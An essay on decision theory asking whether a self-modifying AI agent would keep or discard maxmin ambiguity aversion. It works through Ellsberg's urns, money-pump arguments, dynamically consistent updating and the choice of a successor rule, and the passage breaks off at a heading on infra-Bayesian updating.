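# Would a self-modifying AI agent keep or discard its ambiguity aversion?

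## Ambiguity aversion, self-modification and the question of survival

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In decision theory, a situation is ambiguous when the agent's evidence does not fix a single probability for some event. For example, a gambler may know that a coin is bent, but not how badly or in which direction. An ambiguity-averse gambler would rather bet on a fair coin than on either side of the bent one.

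Economists have studied ambiguity aversion mostly in people, who cannot simply switch it off. An artificial agent that can rewrite its own code can choose whether to keep it. It might turn itself into an expected-utility maximizer, which ranks its options by their average utility under one probability distribution, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. It might keep guarding against the worst probabilities but apply that standard to whole plans instead of single choices. Or it might consider its options and change nothing.

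### Ellsberg's urns and the maxmin rule

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the classic description of ambiguity aversion, using two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, so anywhere from 0 to 100 of them may be red. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A bet on a colour pays $100 if the player draws a ball of that colour and nothing otherwise. Within either urn, most people do not care whether they bet on red or black. But most would rather bet on Urn II than Urn I, whether the colour is red or black.

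Each preference makes sense by itself, but no probability for Urn I is consistent with both. If r is the player's probability of drawing red from Urn I, then preferring to bet on red from Urn II, where the chance is one half, means that r is below one half. Also preferring to bet on black from Urn II means that 1 − r is below one half, so r must be above one half. A small minority of people prefer Urn I for both colours, which is also contradictory because it requires both r and 1 − r to be above one half.

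This was a problem for the leading theory of the time. The statistician Leonard Savage had shown that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility under some probability distribution. One of the axioms, the sure-thing principle, requires that a choice between two actions not depend on what they pay in events where both pay the same. Ellsberg held that in situations like the urns, many reasonable people break the axioms and, after thinking it over, do not wish to obey them. Savage himself stuck to choices that violated the axioms when Ellsberg last tested him.

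Economists needed a rule that would fit such choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, supplied the best-known one. Their idea is that a player facing Urn I has too little information to form one prior, meaning a probability distribution held before the draw. The player therefore works with a set of priors, all the distributions that seem admissible, and values each option by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it:

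V(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P ∈ C }

Here f is the option, u the utility of its outcomes, C the set of priors, and E_P the average taken under one prior P. Under the maxmin rule, the agent chooses the option with the highest V. If C contains a single prior, the rule is ordinary expected-utility maximization. If C contains every possible mix of balls in Urn I, the lowest expected payoff of a bet on red from that urn is $0, because there may be no red balls. The same holds for a bet on black. A bet on either colour from Urn II has an expected payoff of $50 under every prior. The maxmin player therefore picks Urn II both times, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did.

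Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that the maxmin rule describes exactly those preferences that satisfy three familiar conditions (a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and a preference for options that are better in every event) and two less familiar ones, uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence. Uncertainty aversion means that an agent indifferent between two options never ranks a mixture of them lower. Such a mixture can work as a hedge. Half a bet on red and half a bet on black from Urn I together pay $50 whichever ball is drawn, which removes the ambiguity. Certainty-independence means that blending each of two options with the same sure outcome doesn't change their ranking. The classical independence axiom requires this for a blend with any third option, so an agent indifferent between two bets cannot prefer a mixture of them. The theorem shows that maxmin choice is orderly,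 but it covers only a single choice among options, not the choices of an agent that learns something and then has to choose again.

The maxmin rule is also much more averse to ambiguity than most people are. Ellsberg described people as acting as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 subjects who divided their money among three securities. One paid off with a known probability of one-third, and the other two shared the remaining two-thirds in unknown proportion. The researchers fitted a model in which a parameter sets the weight on the worst case, where one half means no ambiguity aversion and 1 means pure maxmin. The best-fitting values clustered just above one half. This model explained the choices better than a model with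 one fixed distribution for 42.9 percent of subjects, and the fixed-distribution model did better for 44.8 percent. The maxmin agent is therefore a poor model of the average person, but it is a useful idealization because its rule is simple enough to follow as the agent rewrites itself.

### The mystery coin

A small example shows how the rule works. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent has no evidence that narrows the range. Two bets cost 50 cents each. Bet 1 pays $1.10 if the coin lands heads, and bet 2 pays $1.10 if it lands tails. The agent values each extra cent equally, so cents can stand in for utility. If p is the probability of heads, bet 1 is worth 110p − 50 cents and bet 2 is worth 110(1 − p) − 50 cents.

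| Expected value in cents | Heads at 0.4 | Heads at 0.5 | Heads at 0.6 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 alone | −6 | +5 | +16 | −6 |
| Bet 2 alone | +16 | +5 | −6 | −6 |
| Both bets | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each bet alone is worth between −6 and +16 cents, depending on the coin. A maxmin agent offered only bet 1 declines it, because the worst case of −6 cents is less than the 0 it gets by walking away. It declines bet 2 alone for the same reason. An expected-utility maximizer that assigns heads a probability of 0.5 accepts either bet, for an expected gain of 5 cents.

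The two refusals reproduce Ellsberg's contradiction. Whatever p is, the values of the two bets add up to 10 cents, so at least one must be worth 5 cents or more, and an agent with a single probability and this utility would take it. The maxmin agent refuses each bet on its own because the outcome depends on a bias it cannot estimate. But it accepts both bets as a package, since it then pays a dollar and collects $1.10 however the coin lands.

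Two other reasons for refusing a bet are easy to confuse with ambiguity aversion. The more common is risk aversion due to diminishing marginal utility. Most people would take a certain $1 billion over an even chance of $10 billion, because the extra billions would add little to their lives. Expected-utility theory accounts for this with a utility function that flattens out as wealth grows. Such a function can also lead an agent to refuse bet 1. An expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the square root of its wealth, and who has only the 50-cent stake, would refuse the bet even if it thought heads and tails equally likely. The same agent with $100 would accept. Replacing the mystery coin with one known to be fair distinguishes risk aversion from ambiguity aversion. The risk-averse agent with 50 cents still refuses, because it objects to the possible loss. The maxmin agent now accepts,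 because the bet has an expected value of 5 cents under the only remaining prior.

The other cause is suspicion. If the person offering bet 1 knows which way the coin leans and stands to profit, the offer is a reason to think that the coin favours tails, and an ordinary expected-utility maximizer will decline. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, think that this accounts for Ellsberg's results, because people learn sound habits where opponents can rig the odds and then misapply them in a laboratory where nobody can. They may well be right about many human subjects. But suspicion is a belief about the person offering the bet, and it goes away when the evidence changes, whereas a maxmin agent's ambiguity aversion is part of its rule for choosing. To keep suspicion out of the example, we assume that whoever offers the bets knows no more about the coin than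 the agent does.

### Rewriting the rule

An agent that makes more than one decision can apply the maxmin rule in two ways. Under choice-by-choice maxmin, it updates every prior in its set on the evidence and applies the rule afresh at each decision. Under policy-level maxmin, it applies the rule once to choose a policy, which is a complete plan for what to do after every possible observation, and then follows that policy.

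The difference matters because a choice-by-choice agent can lack dynamic consistency: it may make a plan and later no longer prefer to follow it, even though nothing has happened that the plan did not foresee. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that ambiguity models in general face this difficulty. They say that an agent that updates a set of priors must either be dynamically inconsistent or update on something besides the facts, such as its own tastes or sunk costs. This inconsistency may expose an agent to a money pump, a sequence of choices in which it gives up, for no gain, something it could have kept for free. People live with such conflicts, or bind themselves with contracts and deadlines. A self-modifying agent has the more drastic option of changing the part of itself that makes the choices.

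Self-modification here means any step by which an agent determines its successor, the system that will act in its place afterwards. The agent might edit its code, retrain its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour), or build a new system and hand over to it. A decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent using it would not choose to replace it when free to do so.

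An agent deciding whether to modify itself can judge the change only by its current rule. Suppose a maxmin agent expects a single offer, bet 1, and can first turn itself into an expected-utility maximizer that uses a probability of 0.5. The modified agent would accept the bet, which the current rule values at its worst case, −6 cents. An unmodified agent would refuse the bet and get 0, so the agent declines the modification. It might choose differently if it expected other offers, so whether it keeps its rule depends on the situations it expects as well as on the rule itself.

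A similar test already existed for people. Al-Najjar and Weinstein take a criterion from later work by Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a decision is rational for someone who does not regret it after seeing it analysed, without learning any new facts. Ellsberg's appeal to what people want on reflection is similar. Reflective stability is stricter in one respect, because the agent can act on the result of its reflection. It is weaker in another, because an agent that uses a bad rule to judge that same rule may decide to keep it. An agent's keeping its ambiguity aversion therefore does not show that the attitude is wise.

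### What might survive

Whether ambiguity aversion would survive self-modification depends on which of three things we mean by it, since they usually occur together but don't have to. The first is the rule of evaluating options by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors. The second is cautious behaviour, which in the example means turning down bet 1 and bet 2 when they are offered singly. The third is the guarantee that the agent's expected utility will not fall below a certain minimum, whichever prior in the set is correct.

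A successor could keep the ambiguity-averse behaviour without the maxmin rule. For example, an expected-utility maximizer that distrusts bookmakers refuses both bets without using a set of priors. A successor could also keep the rule but lose some of the behaviour, because an agent that applies the rule to whole policies may accept a bet it would have refused in isolation. Keeping the guarantee does not always require refusing bets. An agent that takes both bets together has a floor of +10 cents, compared with 0 if it takes neither. But the expected-utility maximizer with a prior of 0.5 gives up the guarantee when it accepts bet 1 alone, because its expected result is −6 cents if the coin leans toward tails.

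The maxmin rule protects against the worst probability in the set, but the worst outcome can still happen. The essay *Knightian uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary maxmin agent named Perry, who gambles heavily as long as the odds are known. Suppose someone offers such an agent a bet on a coin known to be fair, with a $1,000 stake and a $2,001 payout on heads. The bet is worth 50 cents on average, so an agent that values each dollar equally accepts, and half the time it loses the whole stake. The rule also protects only if the true probability lies in the set. If an agent assumes a mystery coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, but it is really 0.3, a bet on heads has a lower expected payoff than the minimum the agent calculated.

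Some designers of AI systems might want their models to be ambiguity averse, and robust training is one conceivable way to make them so. Engineers ordinarily train a model to do well on average over its data. In robust training, they specify a set of distributions and train the model to do well under the worst of them. This resembles the maxmin rule, and Gilboa and Schmeidler noted a formal connection: if the set of priors C is read as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, their axioms yield Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which favours the procedure whose greatest expected loss is smallest. In robust training, however, the engineers pick the set and the objective. A model trained this way might come to choose by the worst case itself and pass the habit on to its successors, or it might score well on the objective without weighing any set of priors when it decides,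 and only experiments can show whether training instils ambiguity aversion.

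## The case that a reflective agent would become an expected-utility maximizer

Suppose training or design has given an agent the maxmin rule, which it applies afresh at every decision. The argument that it would turn itself into an expected-utility maximizer starts from a conflict the agent can foresee. It wants a particular bet now, but it knows it will refuse that bet in a moment, without having learned anything more about the mystery coin.

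### A fair coin picks the bet

Take the mystery coin again, with a chance of heads p somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and add a second coin that everyone knows to be fair. The bookmaker tosses the fair coin. If it lands heads he offers bet 1, the 50-cent bet that the mystery coin lands heads. If it lands tails he offers bet 2, the matching bet on tails. The agent has to say yes or no before the toss. If it says yes, it has an even chance of ending up with either bet, and its expected gain in cents is

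½(110p − 50) + ½(110(1 − p) − 50) = 5.

The unknown p cancels out, so the offer is worth 5 cents under every prior in the set. Its lowest value is therefore also 5 cents, and the maxmin agent accepts.

Now suppose the agent sees the fair coin before it answers. The toss gives it no evidence about the mystery coin, so its set of priors stays the same. After heads, it faces bet 1, which has a worst case of −6 cents, and declines. After tails, it faces bet 2 and declines that too. The agent can predict that looking at the coin will make an offer worth 5 cents worth nothing, so it would pay anything less than 5 cents to answer without looking. If it cannot avoid looking, it would pay the same amount to rewrite itself into an agent that accepts the bet after either result.

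An expected-utility maximizer that gives heads a probability of 0.5 values each bet at 5 cents both before and after the toss, so it accepts in either case. Over a thousand rounds it gains $50 on average, with a standard deviation of about $17, whatever the mystery coin's bias is. An agent that looks at the toss before deciding and applies the maxmin rule afresh each round gains nothing.

The example is strong because the agent would choose the change by its present rule. The agent that expected only bet 1 declined to convert, but here the rewrite is worth 5 cents by the same rule. The agent doesn't have to be persuaded that averaging is more rational than guarding against the worst.

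The example is also rather contrived. Few bookmakers choose their offers by tossing a coin, and the ambiguity cancels exactly only because the two bets mirror each other. The example covers only the maxmin rule, but a recent proof makes it doubtful that milder kinds of ambiguity aversion would avoid the same problem.

### From ambiguity aversion to a preference reversal

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, try to assume as little as possible about the agent. They assume that it can rank any two bets, that its rankings are transitive, that both of these remain true as it learns, and that it does not change its mind about how good the possible outcomes are. They do not assume that it has a set of priors or that it looks at worst cases.

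Their definition of ambiguity aversion can be illustrated with four tickets, each worth $1 if it wins and nothing if it loses. Fair-heads and fair-tails are bets on a fair coin, and mystery-heads and mystery-tails are bets on a mystery coin. The agent is ambiguity-averse if it prefers fair-heads to mystery-heads and also prefers fair-tails to mystery-tails. The general definition replaces the coins with any two propositions, one of which has less ambiguous evidence than the other. If the agent prefers both tickets on the more ambiguous coin, it is ambiguity-seeking, and the same proof applies with the coins exchanged, so an agent cannot avoid the problem by becoming ambiguity-seeking.

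The maxmin agent fits the definition, since it values each fair ticket at 50 cents and each mystery ticket at 40. Agents with much milder ambiguity aversion also fit it. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 0.55 on the worst case and 0.45 on the best. Dembo and colleagues found many of their subjects in this region. The agent values each mystery ticket at 0.55 × 40 + 0.45 × 60 = 49 cents, so it still prefers both fair tickets.

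The main assumption in the proof, Learning Elimination, is that once the agent has learned something for certain, its preferences between bets depend only on what those bets pay in the cases that remain possible. Elga and Gustafsson illustrate it with a lottery that draws one number from 1 to 500. If you learn that the number was either 5 or 18, then to compare two tickets you need to know only what each pays on 5 and on 18.

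Learning Elimination restricts only what the agent prefers after it learns something, so it differs from the sure-thing principle, which restricts what the agent prefers beforehand. The difference matters because many defenders of ambiguity aversion reject the sure-thing principle, and a proof that relied on it would convince none of them. Choice-by-choice maxmin violates the sure-thing principle but satisfies Learning Elimination. When the agent updates each of its priors, the excluded cases get probability zero, so their payoffs no longer affect the calculation. The main way to resist the proof is to deny Learning Elimination, as an agent that sticks to an earlier plan may do.

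Now suppose that someone tells the agent whether the two coins landed on the same side.

If the coins match, fair-heads and mystery-heads win or lose together, so the agent must be indifferent between them. The same is true of fair-tails and mystery-tails.

If the coins differ, fair-heads wins exactly when mystery-tails wins, and fair-tails wins exactly when mystery-heads wins. Suppose that, on learning that the coins differ, the agent would prefer fair-tails to mystery-tails. Each of these tickets now pays the same as one of the heads tickets, so the agent would also prefer mystery-heads to fair-heads. This reverses its initial preference for fair-heads, and learning that the coins match would make it indifferent between the two. The agent could therefore see at the start that this preference would not survive either piece of news. Now suppose instead that, on learning that the coins differ,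 it would like mystery-tails at least as much as fair-tails. Then its initial preference for fair-tails over mystery-tails would not survive either piece of news. Since the agent can rank any two bets, one of these two cases must hold, so an ambiguity-averse agent always has a preference that it expects to lose whatever it learns.

Learning Elimination does not cover news that the agent had treated as negligible, in the way one treats an event of probability zero. But the agent could not have treated either a match or a difference between the coins as negligible and still had both of its original preferences. If it had ignored the possibility that the coins differ, it would have been indifferent between fair-heads and mystery-heads. If it had ignored the possibility that they match, it would have found fair-heads as good as mystery-tails and fair-tails as good as mystery-heads. Preferring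 fair-heads to mystery-heads would then have meant preferring mystery-tails to fair-tails, which contradicts its other original preference.

We can calculate the reversal for the maxmin agent. Before the agent learns whether the coins match, the fair-heads bet wins with probability 0.5. If they match, the fair coin landed heads exactly when the mystery coin did, so the bet's probability of winning becomes p, the mystery coin's probability of heads. If they differ, it becomes 1 − p.

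| | Before the news | Coins match | Coins differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that fair-heads wins | 0.5 | p | 1 − p |
| Chance that mystery-heads wins | p | p | p |
| Maxmin value of fair-heads | 50 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| Maxmin value of mystery-heads | 40 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents |

Whichever answer the agent hears, its precise probability of one half widens to a range from 0.4 to 0.6. Philosophers call this dilation. The agent initially values fair-heads at 10 cents more than mystery-heads, but it knows that learning one true fact about the coins will eliminate the difference.

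### From the reversal to a money pump

To show that the agent's odd pattern of preferences can lead to a loss, Elga and Gustafsson assume that an agent who clearly prefers one bet to another will still prefer it after a small enough penalty is added. This assumption excludes agents that use ambiguity only to break exact ties. Excluding them barely weakens the proof, because such agents can behave just like expected-utility maximizers.

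Let the agent hold fair-heads with a 1-cent charge attached, which makes it worth 49 cents. It can do one of two things:

- It can pay another cent, keep fair-heads at a value of 48 cents, and hear nothing about the coins.
- It can pay nothing and hear whether the coins match. It must then decide whether to keep its ticket or swap it for mystery-heads, which has no charge attached.

The agent foresees that, whichever news it hears, fair-heads will then be worth 40 cents to it, or 39 after the charge, and mystery-heads will be worth 40, so it will swap. (The original 1-cent charge breaks what would otherwise be a tie.) If it doesn't pay the extra cent now, it will therefore end up with mystery-heads, which it currently values at 40 cents. Since 48 is more than 40, it pays.

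Yet it could have kept the 49-cent ticket for free by declining to pay and then declining to swap. The cent bought only protection from its own later choice, and the agent would have paid any amount under 9 cents for that. The milder agent, which puts a weight of 0.55 on the worst case, does the same with smaller sums. If the charge on its ticket is a tenth of a cent, it will pay any amount under nine-tenths of a cent to avoid the news.

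This agent is sophisticated, meaning that it predicts its later choices and takes them into account. An agent that does not do this loses in a different way. Suppose it starts with mystery-heads and a 1-cent bonus, together worth 41 cents, and accepts an offer to exchange them for fair-heads with the 1-cent charge, worth 49. It then hears whether the coins match, and the same person offers to swap fair-heads for plain mystery-heads. It accepts again, because fair-heads with the charge is now worth 39 cents and mystery-heads is worth 40. The agent now has its original ticket without the bonus, so it is a cent poorer however the coins landed.

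Earlier results of this kind left room for objections. Elga and Gustafsson credit Teddy Seidenfeld with a 1988 proof that certain ambiguity-averse agents will make a series of choices that leaves them with something they initially ranked below another outcome they could have secured. His agents reason backwards from the last decision and assume that they will choose rationally at every stage, even at stages they could reach only by mistake. Critics doubt that assumption because they see no reason why an agent that has just made a mistake should expect to choose rationally from then on. In the newer money pump, backward reasoning recommends paying the cent, which ends the game, so the agent needs to predict its behaviour only at points it could reach without having made a mistake.

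### Unread evidence and sunk costs

An agent could accept all this and be willing to lose the cent to keep its attitude to ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein try to show how much else it would have to accept. They use an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Each bet pays 10 units of utility if it wins. A maxmin agent values a bet on black at 3⅓ and a bet on red at nothing, since there may be no red balls. It values a bet on red or yellow at 6⅔, because there are 80 such balls, but a bet on black or yellow at only 3⅓, because there may be no yellow ones.

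Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays 10 on yellow and lets it pick one more winning colour, black or red. It plans to pick red, for a total value of 6⅔. But if someone first tells it that the ball is not yellow, it picks black, because the chance of black now lies between ⅓ and 1 and the chance of red between 0 and ⅔, which gives black the better worst case. The agent therefore ends up with the black-or-yellow bet, which it valued at only 3⅓ at the beginning. If it does not foresee the switch, it will pay a small fee for the ticket when it could have had the black-or-yellow bet for free, and so finish worse off whichever ball comes out. If it does foresee the switch, it would give up as much as 3⅓ units to pick its colour without hearing about the ball.

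Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who paid to avoid looking at the data should feel embarrassed. They find this behaviour even stranger in an ambiguity-averse agent, since the usual excuse for ambiguity aversion is a lack of good information, which one would expect such an agent to want more of.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to the obvious remedy, which is to make a plan and keep to it. In a version of their example, the agent can pay 3 units to add the prize on yellow. If it pays and plans to pick red, the plan is worth 6⅔ − 3 = 3⅔. If it doesn't pay, the best it can do is pick black, which is worth 3⅓. So it pays, and then learns that the ball is not yellow. An agent that keeps to its plan now picks red, although it would have picked black if it had not paid. The 3 units are gone whichever color it picks, and the remaining balls and prizes are the same as if it had not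 paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this sensitivity to sunk costs, an error that economics courses warn against.

That label is a little unfair. The agent chooses red because red and yellow together made a good hedge, and the payment matters only because it bought the yellow half. But the choice still depends on yellow, which is no longer possible, so it violates Learning Elimination. Economists have proposed making such an agent's beliefs consistent with its plan by having it discard the priors that cause the conflict. In this example, it would discard every prior that assigns red a probability below ⅙, which is just enough to make red as attractive as black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent would be adjusting its beliefs to suit a decision it had already made.

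They conclude that agents able to foresee these conflicts "are unlikely to persist in ambiguity aversion". Their reason matters more for a self-modifying agent than for the economic decision-makers they had in mind. A smoker who throws away his cigarettes is restraining a craving he cannot argue himself out of, and a player who makes a binding threat is trying to influence an opponent. An ambiguity-averse agent that avoids information is instead guarding against its own way of representing uncertainty, which it is free to change.

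### What a self-improving system would repair

Steve Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a self-improving system would look for and remove behaviour that wastes its resources. Since departures from expected-utility maximization leave an agent open to avoidable losses, he expected such systems to make their preferences explicit as a utility function and maximize its expected value. He also expected them to protect that function from change, because a successor with different goals would do badly by the original goals.

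The case for conversion depends on ambiguity aversion being part of the agent's method for making choices rather than something it values. In the coin examples, it looks like a part of the method that the agent would repair, because the agent and its successor would both value cents, and the maxmin rule is only a way of getting from cents and probabilities to a choice. But economists who defend ambiguity aversion usually treat it as a taste, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein note. If the agent cares about a guaranteed minimum in the way it cares about cents, then Omohundro's second prediction applies and the agent would defend its ambiguity aversion. The case for conversion is strongest where the agent loses by its own measure, as it does when it pays to answer before the toss.

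Another objection to the maxmin rule involves only a single choice. Suppose the agent has no idea how the mystery coin is bent, so the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case for a bet on heads is then a certain loss, and the agent would refuse to stake 1 cent on heads to win $1 billion. It would refuse the same bet on tails. More information might narrow the range, but as long as the chance of heads could still be 0, the agent would refuse to bet on heads for a prize of any size.

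The rule also requires the agent to decide which of its uncertainties count as ambiguous. Hardly any probability outside a textbook is exact, including the one half that we assign to an ordinary coin, and the evidence does not determine which ones are inexact enough to count. An agent that counted every small doubt as ambiguous would hardly do anything. If it counts only some of them, its behaviour depends on an arbitrary cutoff.

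An agent can also be careful without the rule. An expected-utility maximizer might give the mystery coin an even chance of heads and mind losing a cent one and a half times as much as it enjoys gaining one. Bet 1 then gives it an even chance of gaining 60 cents or losing 50, which it values at ½ × 60 − ½ × 75 = −7.5, so it refuses. It refuses bet 2 for the same reason, but accepts the two together because it then gains 10 cents for certain. The maxmin agent makes exactly the same choices, but this agent makes them because of a single probability and a dislike of losses. As with the risk-averse bettor, bets on a coin known to be fair would tell the two agents apart.

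I give these complaints less weight than the conflict over time, at least as predictions of what the agent would do. They may well convince a designer who has not yet chosen a rule, but a maxmin agent would approve of refusing the billion-dollar bet because the worst case is losing a cent. The agent that minds losses more than gains has a different utility function, so becoming it would mean changing goals.

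### Choosing a successor

Elga and Gustafsson prove that an ambiguity-averse agent will pay to avoid a free choice. This gives the agent a reason to change, but does not determine what it should become. They conclude that such agents are irrational, but accept in a footnote that this conclusion also requires showing that agents with some suitable set of preferences cannot be money-pumped. They also acknowledge the many objections to treating exploitability as a sign of irrationality.

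Two older theorems, both covered in Elga and Gustafsson's survey of earlier work, come closer to specifying what the agent would become. Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton showed in 1993 that if an agent is dynamically consistent and satisfies Savage's axioms, modified to leave out the sure-thing principle, its preferences can be represented with a single probability distribution. This does not by itself establish that the agent ranks its options by expected utility. Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem does establish that, given some background conditions and one main assumption. The assumption is that, in every decision problem, a series of choices is acceptable exactly when the corresponding plan would be acceptable if the agent could choose it all at once. Wanting to stop wasting money gives a maxmin agent a reason to fix the problems it expects to meet, but does not commit it to satisfying Hammond's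 assumptions in every decision problem.

An agent that gave up its ambiguity aversion would also lose the best-known practical reason for keeping a set of priors instead of a single one. *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* challenges the idea that ambiguity aversion is sometimes desirable, and identifies that idea as the central motivation in the literature for using imprecise probabilities, such as sets of priors, in decisions. The agent would still have to choose which prior to keep, and that choice can affect its decisions.

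The agent compares several possible successors in the two games above. In the first game, a fair coin picks the bet and the agent sees the toss before answering. In the second, the agent holds fair-heads with its 1-cent charge and may pay another cent to avoid the news. The table shows the value of each successor's behaviour in cents, calculated in advance using the agent's present maxmin rule.

| Successor | Fair coin picks the bet | Fair-heads with a charge |
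|---|---|---|
| The agent, unchanged | 0 | 48 |
| Expected-utility maximizer, heads at 0.5 | +5 | 40 |
| Expected-utility maximizer, heads at 0.4 | −3 | 49.5 |
| Expected-utility maximizer, heads at 0.48 | +5 | 49.5 |

The seemingly natural successor, which assigns the mystery coin a 0.5 probability of heads, does well in the first game but is worse than no change in the second. It treats the two coins as equivalent, so it always swaps fair-heads for mystery-heads to avoid the one-cent charge. The present agent values mystery-heads at only 40 cents, so it would rather pay the cent and keep its old rule.

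The successor that puts heads at 0.4 does better there. It swaps when the coins match, because the two tickets then pay the same and swapping saves a cent, and it keeps fair-heads when the coins differ. It therefore pays the charge only half the time, whatever the bias of the mystery coin, so the value is 49.5. But in the first game it turns down bet 1 and accepts bet 2, and if the true chance of heads is 0.6, it loses 3 cents on average.

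A prior of 0.48 gives good results in both games, so the present agent could have a reason to become an expected-utility maximizer with that prior. But the evidence about the coin does not favour 0.48 over 0.52. The agent would choose 0.48 because a successor with that prior would act as the maxmin rule prescribes in these two games. A successor with no single prior could earn the same 5 and 49.5 cents by working out the plan with the best worst case for each game at the start and then carrying it out.

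## The case that caution would move from single choices to whole policies

When the agent sees the fair coin before it answers, it turns down both bets, but for incompatible reasons. It refuses bet 1 because the mystery coin might land heads only 40 percent of the time, and bet 2 because it might land heads 60 percent of the time. By refusing both, the agent guards against a coin that is always biased against whichever bet is offered, which none of its priors describes.

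This suggests that the maxmin rule is sound and that the trouble comes from applying it again after every observation. Policy-level maxmin instead uses the maxmin formula once, with a complete policy π in place of a single option:

V(π) = min { E_P[u(π)] : P ∈ C }

In the fair-coin game the agent has four policies to compare, with values in cents averaged over the fair toss.

| Policy | Heads at 0.4 | Heads at 0.5 | Heads at 0.6 | Lowest |
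|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept either bet | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Accept only bet 1 | −3 | +2.5 | +8 | −3 |
| Accept only bet 2 | +8 | +2.5 | −3 | −3 |
| Reject both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent plans to accept either bet, and it no longer matters whether it sees the toss first. In the other game, where it holds fair-heads with a 1-cent charge, its best plan is to swap tickets only if the coins match, which is worth 49.5 cents. If it heard nothing about the coins, its ticket would be worth 49 cents, so the news is worth half a cent to it. The choice-by-choice agent would pay almost 9 cents to avoid the same news. An agent that sticks to a plan never has a reason to pay to avoid information, because it can always plan to ignore what it hears.

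A maxmin agent that rewrites itself before the game begins rates each possible successor by V, the lowest expected utility of the successor's whole policy. No successor can therefore score higher than one that carries out the policy with the highest V. An expected-utility maximizer can tie if its prior leads to the same actions, as the one that gave heads a probability of 0.48 did in these two games, but the agent would have no reason to prefer it.

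### What the agent has to remember

A plan is worth 5 cents only if the agent will still carry it out after the toss. In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen argued for what he called resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and follows it in later choices, so it has to remember only the plan.

Resolve may not be enough for an agent that can edit itself. Suppose that after heads the agent would still rather refuse bet 1, and accepts only because it resolved to. If it can edit its own code at that point, it has a motive to delete the resolve. Changing how the agent updates would be more durable, because after the toss it would then prefer to do what it planned.

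Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced two kinds of update rule in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, a 1991 working paper published as an article in 1993. Under the maximum-likelihood rule, the agent keeps only the priors that gave the observation the highest probability, so it has to remember how well each prior predicted what happened. The rule doesn't help in the fair-coin game. Every prior gave the fair coin an even chance of heads, so the agent discards none and still refuses bet 1.

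Their other rules, which they call Bayesian, apply to a related model of ambiguity in which probabilities need not add up in the usual way. To compare two options after an observation, the agent supposes that both would have paid the same specified amounts if the observation had been different, then ranks the resulting options by its original preferences. If those amounts are what its plan would have paid, the agent repeats the comparison it made at the start and reaches the same answer. This requires it to remember what the plan would have paid after other observations.

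Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, worked out what a maxmin agent must do to be dynamically consistent. After an observation, the agent's chosen plan must still look at least as good as any available plan that would have paid the same had the observation been different. Without that last condition, the requirement would be unreasonably strict. Someone who spreads a fixed budget over bets on several events will wish, once one event has happened, that they had bet it all on that event, and the requirement would wrongly count this wish as an inconsistency.

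Their example uses the urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest red or yellow, but the agent now believes that between 30 and 50 are red. A winning ticket pays $1.20, so each winning ball adds one cent to the ticket's expected value. If yellow pays nothing, the agent values a bet on black at 40 cents and a bet on red at 30, so it plans to bet on black. If yellow also pays, it values the bet on red at 80 cents and the bet on black at 70, so it plans to bet on red.

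Then it learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates every prior and applies the maxmin rule again, it values a bet on black at about 53 cents and a bet on red at about 51, whatever yellow would have paid. So it bets on black both times and breaks its second plan. If it uses the maximum-likelihood rule, it keeps only the prior with 50 red balls, bets on red both times and breaks its first plan.

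Hanany and Klibanoff have the agent update only some of its priors, and which ones it updates depends on its plan. To stay with black, it drops every prior with more than 40 red balls, and to stay with red, it drops every prior with fewer than 40. The agent could therefore keep just the prior with exactly 40 red balls in both games and forget which one it was playing. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this fails once they add a safe option that pays about 63 cents whether the ball is black or red. The agent still prefers its old plans at the start. But to prefer black to the safe option afterwards, it must drop every prior with more than about 36 red balls, and to prefer red it must drop every prior with fewer than about 45, so it can't keep the same prior in both games. In general, the agent has to remember its plan or the alternatives it had, and sometimes both.

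That burden is manageable for a machine. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms for such updates and describes them as easy to implement. The approach also doesn't need an agent as pessimistic as the pure maxmin one, since *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends it to other models of ambiguity aversion.

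In the fair-coin game, though, the agent that sees heads would have to drop every prior that gives the mystery coin less than a 5 in 11 chance of heads, or it would refuse bet 1. It would drop these priors even though the toss carries no information about the mystery coin. Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticized this practice of fitting beliefs to a decision the agent has already made.

### The infra-Bayesian update

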